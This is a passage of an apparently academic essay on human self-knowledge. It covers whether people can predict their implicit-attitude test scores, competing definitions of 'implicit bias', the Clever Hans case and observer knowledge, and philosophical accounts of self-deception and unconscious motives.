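The correlations *between* people were much lower. Suppose Anna scores 0.6 on the Black–White test and 0.2 on the Asian–White test, while Ben scores 0.3 and 0.1. Both predict a slight preference for White people on the first test and none on the second. Each ranks their own scores correctly, but nobody could tell from the predictions that Anna's scores are twice Ben's.

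Hahn and his colleagues think that people like Anna can sense their reactions but don't know, or don't want to say, how strong these are by other people's standards. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, tested this with baked goods, which people have less reason to be embarrassed about. At the University of Cologne, 105 students predicted their scores on five IATs comparing plain bread with bread rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake and sweet pastry, and then took the tests. Goedderz and Hahn compared them with 359 people who had done the original task about social groups in the same laboratory. IAT scores were equally strong on average in both groups. But people readily predicted large preferences for pastries, while for social groups they mostly avoided saying anything stronger than "slightly more positive". As expected, predictions about baked goods more accurately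 indicated whose preferences were stronger.

People could also produce a high within-person correlation without consulting their own feelings. Most people know that racial bias is common and that people tend to like children, so they could predict a typical set of scores. To check for this, the researchers replaced each participant's predictions with those of another participant chosen at random, and repeated this a thousand times. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) used the same check with 86 people who took tests of gender stereotypes, such as the association of men with mathematics and women with language.

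| What the tests were about | Accuracy of own predictions (within-person) | Accuracy of a random other person's predictions | Correlation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social groups | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender stereotypes | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Baked goods | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

People's own predictions were more accurate than a stranger's in every case, but only slightly so for social groups and gender stereotypes. Most of the accuracy on those topics could have come from knowing how people in general respond. The predictions about baked goods are better evidence of self-knowledge, because tastes in pastry vary more and a stranger's predictions were only half as accurate.

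Even this comparison doesn't establish privileged access, because the random stranger was predicting his own scores and knew nothing about the person he was paired with. A fair comparison would use predictions about her from someone who knows her well, such as a friend who has often heard her order cake.

Goedderz and Hahn partly answer this. They also asked the students how much they liked each item. These ratings correlated with the IAT scores at 0.30, but added nothing once the researchers took the predictions into account. So the predictions contained information that the ratings did not. That information could have come from a gut reaction to the pictures. But the prediction question also resembled the test more closely than the rating question did, since it showed the same pictures and asked for the same comparison, and this alone might have made the predictions more accurate.

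People's predictions of their test scores may also reflect more than their attitudes. *What Cognitive Mechanisms Do People Reflect on When They Predict IAT Scores?* reanalyses Hahn's data with a model that separates the associations a test activates from the person's success in overcoming them. A combination of the two fitted the predictions better than either did alone. A person who expects a low score may therefore feel little bias, or may feel some and expect to control it.

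### Feeling it or working it out

Researchers have repeated the basic result many times, though not always independently. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 exact replications that Hahn had run or closely supervised. People predicted the pattern of their scores in all 17, with a corrected average correlation of 0.56 (0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online). *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, a conference poster by Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023), found that people could also predict their results on two other indirect measures. A 2025 paper, *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, extends the finding to different ways of asking for the prediction.

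Morris and Kurdi (2023), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, used many more topics and thousands of online participants, and found a considerably weaker effect than Hahn had. Participants still predicted their own scores much better than observers who knew only demographic facts such as their age and race. But their predictions followed their stated attitudes more closely than they followed their IAT scores.

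This matters because a person can usually get some idea of her score from her stated attitudes. If she knows that she likes cake more than bread, she can work out that she will probably be faster when cake shares a key with good words, even if she feels no reaction to the pictures.

*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, a preprint, reports eight experiments with 6,794 people that tried to remove this clue. The researchers used training to create new attitudes, pushing what people said about a target in one direction and their indirect test results in the other. People's predictions of their results shifted in the direction of their stated attitudes, though they should have shifted in the direction of the results if people could sense the attitude behind the test. Individuals' predictions did correlate with their results, but much more weakly among people whose two attitudes conflicted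 (0.11) than among those whose attitudes agreed (0.38). The preprint concludes that these attitudes are largely unconscious and that people predict them mainly by inference.

The experiments are good evidence that people rely on their stated opinions when they predict their scores, and they cast doubt on any claim of self-knowledge based only on familiar topics. They are weaker evidence about long-standing attitudes. Someone may feel very little of a reaction she acquired in a laboratory a few minutes ago, whereas she feels a lifelong fear of dogs every time she meets one. Yet the experiments also suggest that the worst predictors are people who sincerely hold one opinion and react in line with another, and these are the people who most interest researchers on prejudice.

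### How an attitude could become known

People may both feel an attitude and infer it, as in the "self-inference model" that Wilhelm Hofmann and Timothy Wilson proposed in 2010. In their model, the attitude behind an IAT score is an association, such as a link in memory between an accent and something unpleasant. The link is not a thought that could be true or false, and people can't inspect it directly. They can only notice its effects and infer the attitude from them.

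To recognise her attitude, the manager who dislikes an accent would have to get through three steps. First, the attitude must produce a valid cue, something that reliably goes with it. The cue could be a feeling, such as unease when the applicant speaks, or a piece of behaviour, such as ending the interview early. She must then notice the cue and, third, use it to judge what her attitude is. She could fail at any step. The association may be too weak to make her uneasy, she may be too busy with her notes to notice the unease, or she may notice it and blame the stuffy room.

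Hofmann and Wilson found some support in earlier studies for each step. In an analysis of 57 topics, people's statements agreed more closely with indirect measures when the topic was familiar and important to them, as one would expect if stronger attitudes produced clearer feelings.

The second step depends on attention, and what people attend to seems to matter more than how often they look inward. People who habitually reflect on themselves showed no closer agreement between their statements and their test scores. Gawronski and Etienne LeBel (2008) had some people concentrate on their feelings about something before they reported their attitude, and others concentrate on their reasons for liking or disliking it. Self-reports agreed substantially with the indirect measure among people who concentrated on their feelings, but hardly at all among those who concentrated on their reasons.

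People are worse than strangers at noticing what their own behaviour reveals. In three studies, Hofmann and colleagues showed people videos of themselves and had them rate their own nonverbal behaviour. These ratings were almost unrelated to their scores on indirect tests of traits such as anxiety, although strangers could pick up the relevant information from the same videos.

At the third step, a person may notice a cue and then give it little weight. Someone deciding what she thinks of a car will consider its price and fuel consumption as well as her first reaction, so her final opinion may differ from that reaction. People's statements tend to agree more with their scores on indirect tests when they have to answer too quickly to consider anything else. A person may also reject the cue altogether. People who are strongly motivated to avoid prejudice show less agreement between their statements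 and their scores. This could be because they dismiss feelings that don't fit their view of themselves, or because they are more careful about what they tell researchers.

The third step is also a reason not to infer ignorance when what people say disagrees with their test results. A manager might say, "I bristle at that accent, but I have nothing against the people who speak with it." If a questionnaire records only the second half of her sentence, she will look unaware of a reaction she has just described. The same objection applies to Gawronski and LeBel's result, since people who were thinking about reasons may have been reporting a considered opinion rather than misreporting a feeling. Hahn's method avoids this problem because people predict their reactions, whether or not they endorse them.

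The model also changes what it would mean to say that people predict their scores by inference, because they may be inferring from private evidence. A woman who predicts her score from a feeling of unease has such evidence, since nobody else can feel it. If she predicts it from the opinions she expresses at dinner, her friends could do the same. The preprint's experiments show that people often rely on their opinions, but they don't show that people lack private feelings to rely on.

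If people can predict their scores, it is odd that so many are surprised by them. Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, suggests that these attitudes are "preconscious", meaning that people don't notice them until they pay attention to them. This is close to Hahn and Goedderz's view that they are sometimes unconscious as a state but not as a trait. In six studies, Hahn and Gawronski, in *Facing one's implicit biases*, found that people reported more bias and were readier to admit to it after predicting their responses to pictures of minority groups. Taking an IAT without predicting the result did not have this effect. Surprise may also come from how the scores are labelled. A man who thought his preference was slight may be shocked to see it labelled "strong", even though he correctly predicted which of his scores would be highest.

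### What should "implicit bias" mean?

These findings matter for the term "implicit bias", which some researchers use for bias that people don't notice and others for bias that they don't intend. Gawronski (2019) traces the disagreement to two origins. One line of research began with attitudes that come to mind automatically when a person encounters the object of the attitude. The other, which led to the IAT, began with implicit memory, in which past experiences affect people who don't remember them, as with the amnesic patients and their word lists.

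Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, follow the second tradition when they write of attitudes and stereotypes "of which the actor may lack awareness". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* definition, quoted in Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022), is closer to the first tradition. It says that implicitly biased people act on their prejudices and stereotypes "without intending to do so".

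One argument for the unnoticed sense of "implicit" is that it picks out a special problem. A person who doesn't know that race is affecting her decisions can't correct for it, and she will sincerely deny it if asked. This sense also matches the word's meaning in memory research. But the evidence that people have biased attitudes they don't know about is weak. Gawronski, Alison Ledgerwood and Paul Eastwick (2022) therefore proposed applying the word to behaviour. On their definition, a bias is implicit if someone's social group affects how a person responds and she is unaware of the effect. This definition concerns impact awareness, and a high IAT score doesn't establish that a person has a bias of this kind.

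Those who prefer the unintended sense can point out that many biased people know quite a lot about their bias. Replication Index notes that one popular definition, on which stereotypes pass spontaneously through people's minds, implies that people are aware of them. Schmader, Dennehy and Baron (2022), in *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, say that implicit bias is "not necessarily unconscious". They call bias implicit when someone who wants to treat people equally fails to do so because she is unaware of a stereotype or attitude or can't control its influence. They call the bias explicit if she doesn't care about treating people equally.

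Suppose two managers, Helen and Ruth, both want to be fair, and both mark an applicant down because of his accent. Helen feels herself bristle when he speaks, tries to ignore it, and realises afterwards that she failed. Ruth feels nothing unusual and thinks she judged only his qualifications. Both count as implicitly biased under Schmader's definition because they are biased without intending to be, but only Ruth counts as implicitly biased under the unnoticed definition.

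The unnoticed definition is awkward in Ruth's case too, because her bias stops being implicit if a colleague convinces her that the accent affected her marks, even though the way she marked the applicant hasn't changed. The unintended definition avoids this, but it puts her in the same category as Helen, who needs different help. Ruth needs to find out there is a problem, while Helen already knows and needs a way to prevent it, such as marking written answers before she meets anyone.

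Since the evidence that people are unaware of these biases is limited, "unintended" seems the better general definition. A researcher who also thinks that a biased person didn't notice the bias can say so and provide separate evidence. The distinction matters in practice because many companies train their staff on the assumption that people will stop being biased once they know about their biases. Schmader and colleagues describe a field experiment at a large professional services firm, where some employees watched an hour-long video about bias and how to control it. These employees expressed more support for women and a stronger intention to promote inclusion than employees who watched a video on another subject. But when they could later mentor new colleagues or nominate someone for recognition, they were no more likely to support women.

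Even an employee who learned her exact IAT score would know only how quickly she had sorted some words and pictures. To know whether an applicant missed out on the job because of his accent, she would still have to find out how she would have marked the same answers in a different accent.

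## When do observers know the causes of a person's behaviour better than the person does?

A manager can't easily find out for herself how she would have marked the same answers if they had been spoken in a different accent. But a colleague could find out by asking her to mark recordings of actors reading similar answers in several accents and comparing her marks. He would then know something about her marking that she did not, even though he has no special access to her mind.

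In the best-known case of this kind, the people who did not know what they were doing were asking questions of a horse.

### The horse that did fractions

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse called Hans that seemed able to read, count and calculate. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. Von Osten charged nothing, and Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away, so it was hard to believe that von Osten was tricking people.

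Thirteen men examined the horse that September, including zoologists, a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. The circus manager, who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched von Osten's behaviour as a whole, while others each watched his eyes, head or hands. None of them saw a signal, and they reported that nobody was using tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind.

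Pfungst, one of Stumpf's co-workers, then took over the testing, which he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes letting the questioner see the card and sometimes not. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders to see what happened when the horse couldn't see the questioner.

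| Condition | Correct answers | Correct answers when the condition did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| The questioner knew the number on the card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| The questioner knew the sum | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Hans could see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

In the first two tests, Pfungst mixed trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he didn't, so tiredness or stubbornness in the horse couldn't explain the failures. The results showed that Hans depended on something he saw, and Pfungst found it by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

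Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

So the sign was visible to the naked eye, at least with practice, although the thirteen men had failed to see it. Stumpf admitted that he had not believed a horse could see a movement that a circus manager missed. Even after he published the explanation, spectators who knew what to look for kept returning to the courtyard and declaring that there was nothing to see.

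### What the questioners could feel

The questioners did not know they were moving. Pfungst himself got correct answers from Hans for some time before he discovered that he was giving the same sign as von Osten.

He then played the horse's role in a laboratory. Twenty-five people, one at a time, concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched them for the signal to stop. All but two gave the signal, usually by moving less than a millimetre. Only a few noticed that they had moved, and none worked out what he was looking for. People he told about the movements found them very hard to suppress.

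He could also read simple thoughts. Twelve people chose among a few ideas, such as "up", "left" and "no", and he named the right one in 73 per cent of 350 trials, compared with at most 25 per cent by guessing. In another experiment, people chose among four words, such as "ibis" and "plover", and he answered each word by moving his arm in a different direction. Some people soon began, without knowing it, to move their heads in the same directions when they thought of the words. He astonished them by saying that they had meant to think of one word and then changed to another. He could do this only because he had given them so few words to choose from.

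The questioners did know some things that Pfungst could not see. By attending to his own experience when he questioned Hans, Pfungst found that he got correct answers only when he expected the number intensely. He felt tension grow in his head and neck, then suddenly release when the number came. In one laboratory trial, he stopped at 3 because he saw the other person's head jerk. That person had been thinking of 4, and wrote separately that the tension had been too great to get beyond 3. It took both Pfungst's report of the movement and the other person's report of the tension to explain the mistake.

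The questioner therefore had content awareness without impact awareness, because he knew what number he was expecting but not that the expectation made him move his head or that the horse responded to the movement.

Von Osten tested his own theory, that Hans could hear questions he spoke only in his mind. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by covering his mouth and nose, Hans got 95 per cent of 20 trials wrong, but when he let it through, Hans got all 28 right. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst had not even thought the question. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's expectations had influenced his results. In von Osten's failed trials Hans always tapped too many times, as he would if the head jerk came late.

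Even a controlled comparison can give the wrong answer when the experimenter knows which result to expect and can affect it. The experimenters in Brussels who expected primed students to walk slowly may have influenced their results in this way.

### Does a bystander know as much as the person herself?

Pfungst could control what the questioner knew and what the horse saw. Ordinary observers rarely have such control, but Nisbett and Wilson argued that even a bystander with a one-line description of the situation knows as much about why people make a judgement as those people do. If people explain their judgements by picking a plausible cause, a bystander can pick the same one.

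Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied whether the reader expected to meet the applicant and whether the file said each of four things: that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how each of the five factors had influenced each rating. The observers were other people who saw no file and only answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

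Nisbett and Bellows worked out the true effect of each detail by comparing the average ratings of readers whose file included it with those of readers whose file did not. They then correlated these effects with the average effects that readers reported.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
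| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Neither group was accurate on the other three judgements, and both tended to make the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same popular theories, and proposed that a person's correct report should not count as awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's.

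Checking whether readers do better than observers is a useful test of privileged access, and it is stronger here because the readers had far more information and still did no better. But requiring people to do better than observers is too strict as a definition of awareness. A woman who has just broken her leg knows that it hurts to stand because the leg is broken, even though a doctor with the X-ray knows this too. And when observers already score 0.98, readers can hardly do better, however good their introspection is.

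The correlations are also imprecise, because each is calculated from only five pairs of numbers. With five pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.94 to 0.79. The close agreement between readers and observers is harder to dismiss, because it appeared on all four judgements.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of the same data gave clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. Averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes the applicant seem human to one reader, who likes her two points more as a result, but has no effect on another, fussier reader.

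| | True effect of the coffee on liking | Her own report | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving reader | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Fussy reader | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the readers' estimates are no more accurate than the observer's, since both average zero and the true average effect is one point. But the readers' reports differ by two points, exactly as the true effects do. Both readers overestimate the harm coffee does, perhaps because they share a theory about clumsiness, yet each knows something about her own reaction that the observer does not.

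Each real reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody knows how the coffee affected any particular reader. A researcher can check whether readers who said the coffee had raised their liking did like the applicant more. But a reader might first notice that she liked the applicant and then decide that the coffee must have helped, which would produce the same pattern even if she had no access to the cause.

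Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position so that no evidence could refute it, and had never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report. They recommended asking when people have access to these processes instead of whether they ever do. That seems right, given how much better the readers did on intelligence than on liking.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes a different objection. It argues that the agreement between participants and observers, which Nisbett and Wilson took as a sign of poor introspection, has more than one possible explanation. Both groups may have had the same theory about what influences people, but they may also have guessed what the experimenter wanted to hear. To find out whether participants could have guessed this, researchers sometimes describe an experiment to outsiders and ask how they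 would respond. If the outsiders' answers match the participants', the participants may just have been trying to please the experimenter.

A better test has each person make many choices. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* tested people this way and found that they were more accurate about themselves than informed observers were. In a student thesis, however, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine ways, and only 12.9 per cent correctly named the factor that had mattered most in their choices. Picking a factor at random would be correct about 11 per cent of the time.

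But 27 choices are not many for estimating the importance of nine factors. If someone cares about taste and price almost equally, a few odd choices could lead the researcher to rank the wrong one first and count a correct self-report as a mistake.

### Friends and strangers

Observers who know someone well have an advantage that Nisbett and Bellows's observers lacked. Simine Vazire (2010) compared what people know about their own personalities with what their friends and strangers know. In her study, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. The participants then took a series of tests that independently measured the same traits.

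People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, while their friends best judged their intelligence and creativity. Everyone, including the strangers, judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well.

Vazire explains this by how visible a trait is and how much people care about having it. Anxiety is mostly feelings, which other people can miss, and it is not too painful to admit. Talkativeness is easy for anyone to see. Intelligence also shows in behaviour, but most people badly want to be intelligent, which distorts their view of themselves more than their friends' view of them.

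Knowing a person's traits doesn't establish what caused a particular act. A friend may know that a woman is anxious but wrongly think anxiety made her leave a party, when she had a train to catch. But if Vazire's explanation also holds for causes, people should know best about causes that they feel and others can't see, such as the craving that the guest hid from his host. Observers should know best about causes that affect visible behaviour and that the person would be ashamed to admit, such as a manager's dislike of an accent. This is plausible, but Vazire's study didn't test it.

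### Watching, comparing and measuring

Melvin Snyder and colleagues (1979) studied a cause that people would be ashamed to admit. They had people choose between two seats, each in front of a television and beside a stranger. One stranger wore a leg brace. When both televisions were showing the same film, 58 per cent of people sat with the stranger in the brace, but only 17 per cent did when the films were different. The researchers varied which film went with which stranger, so people who cared only about the film would have sat with the stranger in the brace about half the time.

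Someone watching a single participant could not have discovered this, because a man who walks over to the other seat looks the same whether he is avoiding a disabled person or just likes that film. When Snyder and colleagues removed the difference between the films, and with it the innocent explanation, people stopped avoiding the stranger in the brace. The comparison shows that some people were using the choice of film as an excuse, but not which ones, or whether they knew they were doing it. Someone who thinks "good, I can say it was the film" would behave the same way as someone who sincerely believes it was the film.

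A person who only watches can still see what someone did and what was happening at the time, and can often rule out causes that were absent. But if two possible causes are always present together, she can't tell by watching which one produced the behaviour. The men in von Osten's courtyard saw a horse, Hans, give the right answer to a questioner who already knew it, and they would have seen the same thing if Hans could do arithmetic.

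A controlled comparison separates such causes by changing one and leaving the other alone. It shows that something makes a difference, but not how. The blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, but the result would have been the same if he had been watching for a smile.

An observer who measures the body or brain may find an intermediate step, but then has to show that it affects the behaviour. Pfungst and his colleagues used two stopwatches to check that the questioner's head jerk came before the horse's response. For two of the three questioners it usually did. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, it came first in most trials in only three of six series. Even perfect timings would have shown only that the jerk came first, not that Hans was responding to it. The deciding evidence was that Hans obeyed movements made on purpose.

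Measurements of the brain raise the same problem. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues scanned people who were pressing a left or right button whenever they felt like it. Using scans from several seconds before a person reported having decided, they could predict which button the person would press about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This could mean that the brain had begun to settle the choice before the person knew of it. But Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) could predict such choices about as well from people's previous button presses alone. The early activity may be only a trace of a person's habit of alternating, or a slight leaning that she could easily overrule.

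Measurements can also conflict with what people say, and it is not obvious which to believe. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues (1969) in which people agreed to repeat a task with painful electric shocks. Those given a weak reason for doing so sweated less in response to the shocks, and learned faster, than those given a good reason. Zimbardo proposed that people with a weak reason justified their decision to themselves by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful than the others did.

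Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most experiments of this type, and inferred that people change their minds without knowing it. Smith and Miller saw that the results could also count against the theory. If people's behaviour changes as the theory predicts but they report none of the thoughts that are supposed to have changed it, perhaps they had no such thoughts and something else changed their behaviour. Whether people changed their minds unconsciously or not at all, they would sweat the same amount and report no such thoughts. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* argues that researchers need richer data and analyses to isolate unconscious processes. Here they would need a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

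### Causes that nobody has detected

Scientists often suggest causes first and find them later, although some people would say there is no reason to believe in a cause until someone detects it. Astronomers had known for years that Uranus was not moving as they predicted. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to explain this. He wrote to the Berlin Observatory, and astronomers there found Neptune on the night his letter arrived. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit without it.

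Both planets were reasonable suggestions because each would have had effects astronomers could look for. Stumpf was in a similar position in September 1904. He suspected that questioners were giving some unintentional sign of a kind nobody had yet identified, and thought it might be a faint whisper through the nose. He was wrong about the whisper, but his suspicion led to tests that could also have shown there was no such sign.

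Von Osten also explained the horse's behaviour by something nobody had detected. When Hans failed because the questioner did not know the answer, von Osten said that the horse had sensed the man's ignorance and lost respect for him. On this view a correct answer proves that Hans can think, and so does a wrong one. (The horse would also need some sign from the questioner in order to sense his ignorance, which is what Stumpf suspected in the first place.)

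A cause that no possible measurement could detect is a harder case. If an internal cause makes a difference to what someone does, it has at least one effect that somebody could observe. But two different causes might have the same effects in every situation anyone could arrange, and the evidence would never favour one over the other. The cause may also have left no trace. Suppose a man hums a tune on the stairs, either because he heard it from a passing car or because he remembered it from school. The car has gone, and he has forgotten both. One of these explanations may well be true, but nobody will ever know which.

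It makes sense to say that an undetectable cause might exist, but not to be confident about one, let alone to tell someone that it is the real reason for what he did.

### What observers get wrong

Observers are most likely to make the same mistakes as the agent when they can rely only on the same common sense. When Nisbett and Wilson told people about the experiment in which students overheard a seizure, those people denied that the presence of other listeners would affect their own behaviour or anyone else's, as the original participants had. Other observers guessed which of the memorised word pairs would influence people's answers. Their guesses agreed to some extent with the participants' reports, but both were slightly worse than chance at identifying which pairs had influenced the answers.

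Nisbett and Wilson mention other habits of thought that would mislead an observer as easily as an agent. People overlook the effects of things that did not happen, such as a greeting they did not receive. They also expect large events to have large causes, which may be why so many people struggle to accept that one insignificant man killed President Kennedy.

Observers also make mistakes. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, argue that people judge others in three steps: they identify what someone is doing, infer what sort of person would do it, and then adjust for the situation. The third step is the easiest to disrupt. In one experiment, people watched a silent film of a woman who looked anxious, with captions saying that she was discussing embarrassing topics such as her sexual fantasies. Viewers with no other task adjusted for the topics. Viewers who had to memorise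 the topics adjusted much less, and tended to conclude that she was an anxious person, even though the topics they were memorising could explain her anxiety.

Most observers in daily life are busy, even if only with working out what to say next. Spaulding notes in *Mind Misreading* that most people think they are good at understanding what others believe, want and feel, yet regularly get it wrong. So if an observer tells a person that she snapped at a colleague out of jealousy, she should ask what evidence he has. If he has seen her with many colleagues and she snaps only at the successful ones, he may know something she doesn't. If he saw it happen only once, he probably has less information than she does and the same theories about why people behave as they do.

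People are also more inclined to see unconscious causes in others than in themselves. In a series of questionnaires, 689 people were less willing to accept unconscious mental processes in themselves than in other people, whether the questions were about the past, present or future. The difference was greatest when they imagined specific situations, and they were especially reluctant to accept that intending, sensing, believing and thinking could be unconscious.

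The psychologist Emily Pronin calls a related habit the introspection illusion. People who want to know whether they are biased look inward, giving little weight to their own behaviour, and if they find no biased thoughts they conclude that they are not biased. But they judge other people by behaviour and distrust what those people say about their own thoughts, even when they have a detailed account of those thoughts to read.

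Some of this difference is reasonable. People have their own thoughts as evidence but only hear about other people's, and other people sometimes lie. But if Hans's questioners had searched their minds while he was tapping, they would have found only a number and some tension, even though they were moving. If a manager examines her feelings, finds no dislike of an applicant's accent and concludes that her marks were fair, she should ask herself whether she would accept that argument from a colleague.

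## Can people pursue a motive that they hide from themselves?

A manager who searches her feelings and finds no dislike of an accent may have none, or she may have missed it. Freud would have raised another possibility, that she has a motive for not finding it. For example, if she prides herself on being fair, she may not want to discover that she isn't.

The same could be true of the man who arranges his career around outdoing his brother, if people can aim at something without knowing it.

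### Out of reach, or kept out of reach

In *Psychoanalytic contributions in distinguishing willful ignorance and rational knowledge avoidance*, Kam (2023) distinguishes Freud's dynamic unconscious from the "cognitive unconscious" of laboratory psychology by what stops a person from becoming aware of something. The obstacle is the person's own motive in the dynamic unconscious, but has nothing to do with what she wants in the cognitive unconscious. An amnesic patient, for example, will happily read the experimenter's records.

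*Have we vindicated the motivational unconscious yet?* (Billon, 2011) describes Mary, whose doctors have just told her she has cancer. She says they are wrong and seems to believe it, but she avoids doctors and any conversation about medicine. If someone offered Mary her medical records, she would probably leave the room.

On Billon's definition, a repressed state belongs to the dynamic unconscious only if it can also motivate the person's actions. A motive in this sense gives the person a reason for the action, as well as causing it. The word pair "ocean-moon" may cause a student to say "Tide", but it gives him no reason to say it. So most experiments on unnoticed influences, even good ones, are not evidence for hidden motives.

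Freud argued in 1915 that unconscious motives best explained behaviour that otherwise made no sense. Long before Freud, the Roman poet Lucretius seems to have attributed some irrational behaviour to a fear of death that people did not acknowledge.

### What the censor has to know

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another. A liar knows the truth and intends his victim to believe something else. If Mary deceives herself in this way about being ill, she must believe both that she is ill, as the liar, and that she is well, as the victim. She must also carry out a plan that would fail as soon as she knew about it. Freud's theory could explain how she does both, because it allows her to believe that she is ill, and intend to hide it, without being conscious of the belief or the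 intention.

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre objected to Freud's account of how people hide motives from themselves. Freud had described a censor in the mind that keeps unacceptable wishes out of consciousness. Sartre argued that the censor can't do this unless it can tell which wishes to keep out, so it must know what they are. His example was patients who become evasive or break off treatment just as the analyst gets close to the truth. If the patient doesn't know how close the analyst is, the censor must know. Freud would then have moved the self-deception from the patient to the censor without explaining it.

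One could reply that a filter doesn't have to understand what it blocks, just as an email program can keep out advertisements without knowing what they are for. This answers Sartre, but it gives up what made Freud's theory distinctive, because repression that works like an email filter happens in Mary without her doing it for a reason.

Billon thinks that Sartre misread Freud as dividing the person into separate agents, but that a similar problem arises without any division. Suppose a man closes the door of a lecture room and shuts out a noisy latecomer he hasn't seen. He didn't keep the latecomer out intentionally, because he wasn't aware of him. By the same reasoning, a person can't intentionally repress a fear unless they are aware of it, in which case the fear isn't unconscious.

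### Dividing the mind

Some philosophers accept the division of the mind that Sartre objected to. David Pears thought that part of a person's mind could act as a separate centre of agency and deceive the rest. Davidson was more cautious, and described the self-deceived person as having a single mind that is not fully integrated, so that the person never considers the contradictory beliefs together.

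Billon makes a good objection to separate agents. The part of Mary that believes she is well benefits from the deception, but that benefit doesn't by itself give the part that knows she is ill a motive to deceive it. Davidson avoids this problem by denying that the parts are agents, but then it is unclear who does the deceiving.

A person can also deceive her later self without ever believing a contradiction. Someone who dreads the dentist, for example, might leave an appointment out of her diary, hoping to forget it, and then forget it. But Mary is still avoiding doctors, so she doesn't seem to have simply forgotten.

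### Bias without a plan

Alfred Mele thinks that people can deceive themselves without intending to. Billon illustrates Mele's view with a young man whose father has just died. The son comforts himself by remembering the times when his father was kind, gradually forgets the other times, and ends up believing that his father was a gentle man. His wish for comfort affects what he remembers and therefore what he believes, but he never intends to mislead himself, and neither he nor a censor in his mind has to know what is being hidden.

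Billon has two objections to Mele's account. People want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so Mele has to explain why a wish changes belief in some cases and not in others. Bias alone also doesn't explain inner conflict. If Mary has simply come to believe that she is well, that belief doesn't explain why she avoids doctors.

Mele answers the first objection by saying that it depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. A parachutist badly wants his parachute to be sound, but he still checks it. The second objection also seems weaker than Billon supposes, because Mary may suspect that she is ill without knowing that she is. Similarly, someone who thinks there is probably no spider in the shed may still send her husband in to fetch the rake, in case there is one.

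Better evidence of conflict comes from patients who deny that they are paralysed. V. S. Ramachandran described one who said that her paralysed left arm belonged to her father. When he asked her to touch her nose with her left hand, she used her right hand to lift the left one to her nose. Anthony Marcel and colleagues (2004) asked such patients how well they could do tasks that need two hands, and how well the questioner could do them if he were in the patient's condition. Depending on the measure, between 15 and 50 per cent of those with damage to the right side of the brain overestimated ability more when asked about themselves than when asked about the questioner.

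Some of these patients evidently have information about their paralysis that they don't use when they talk about themselves. It is less clear that they are hiding it from themselves. One patient, who was paralysed and blind, denied her paralysis but admitted her blindness, and it is hard to see why she would have been keener to hide the paralysis. Since all these patients have brain damage, the mismatch between the information they have and what they say may have nothing to do with what they want.

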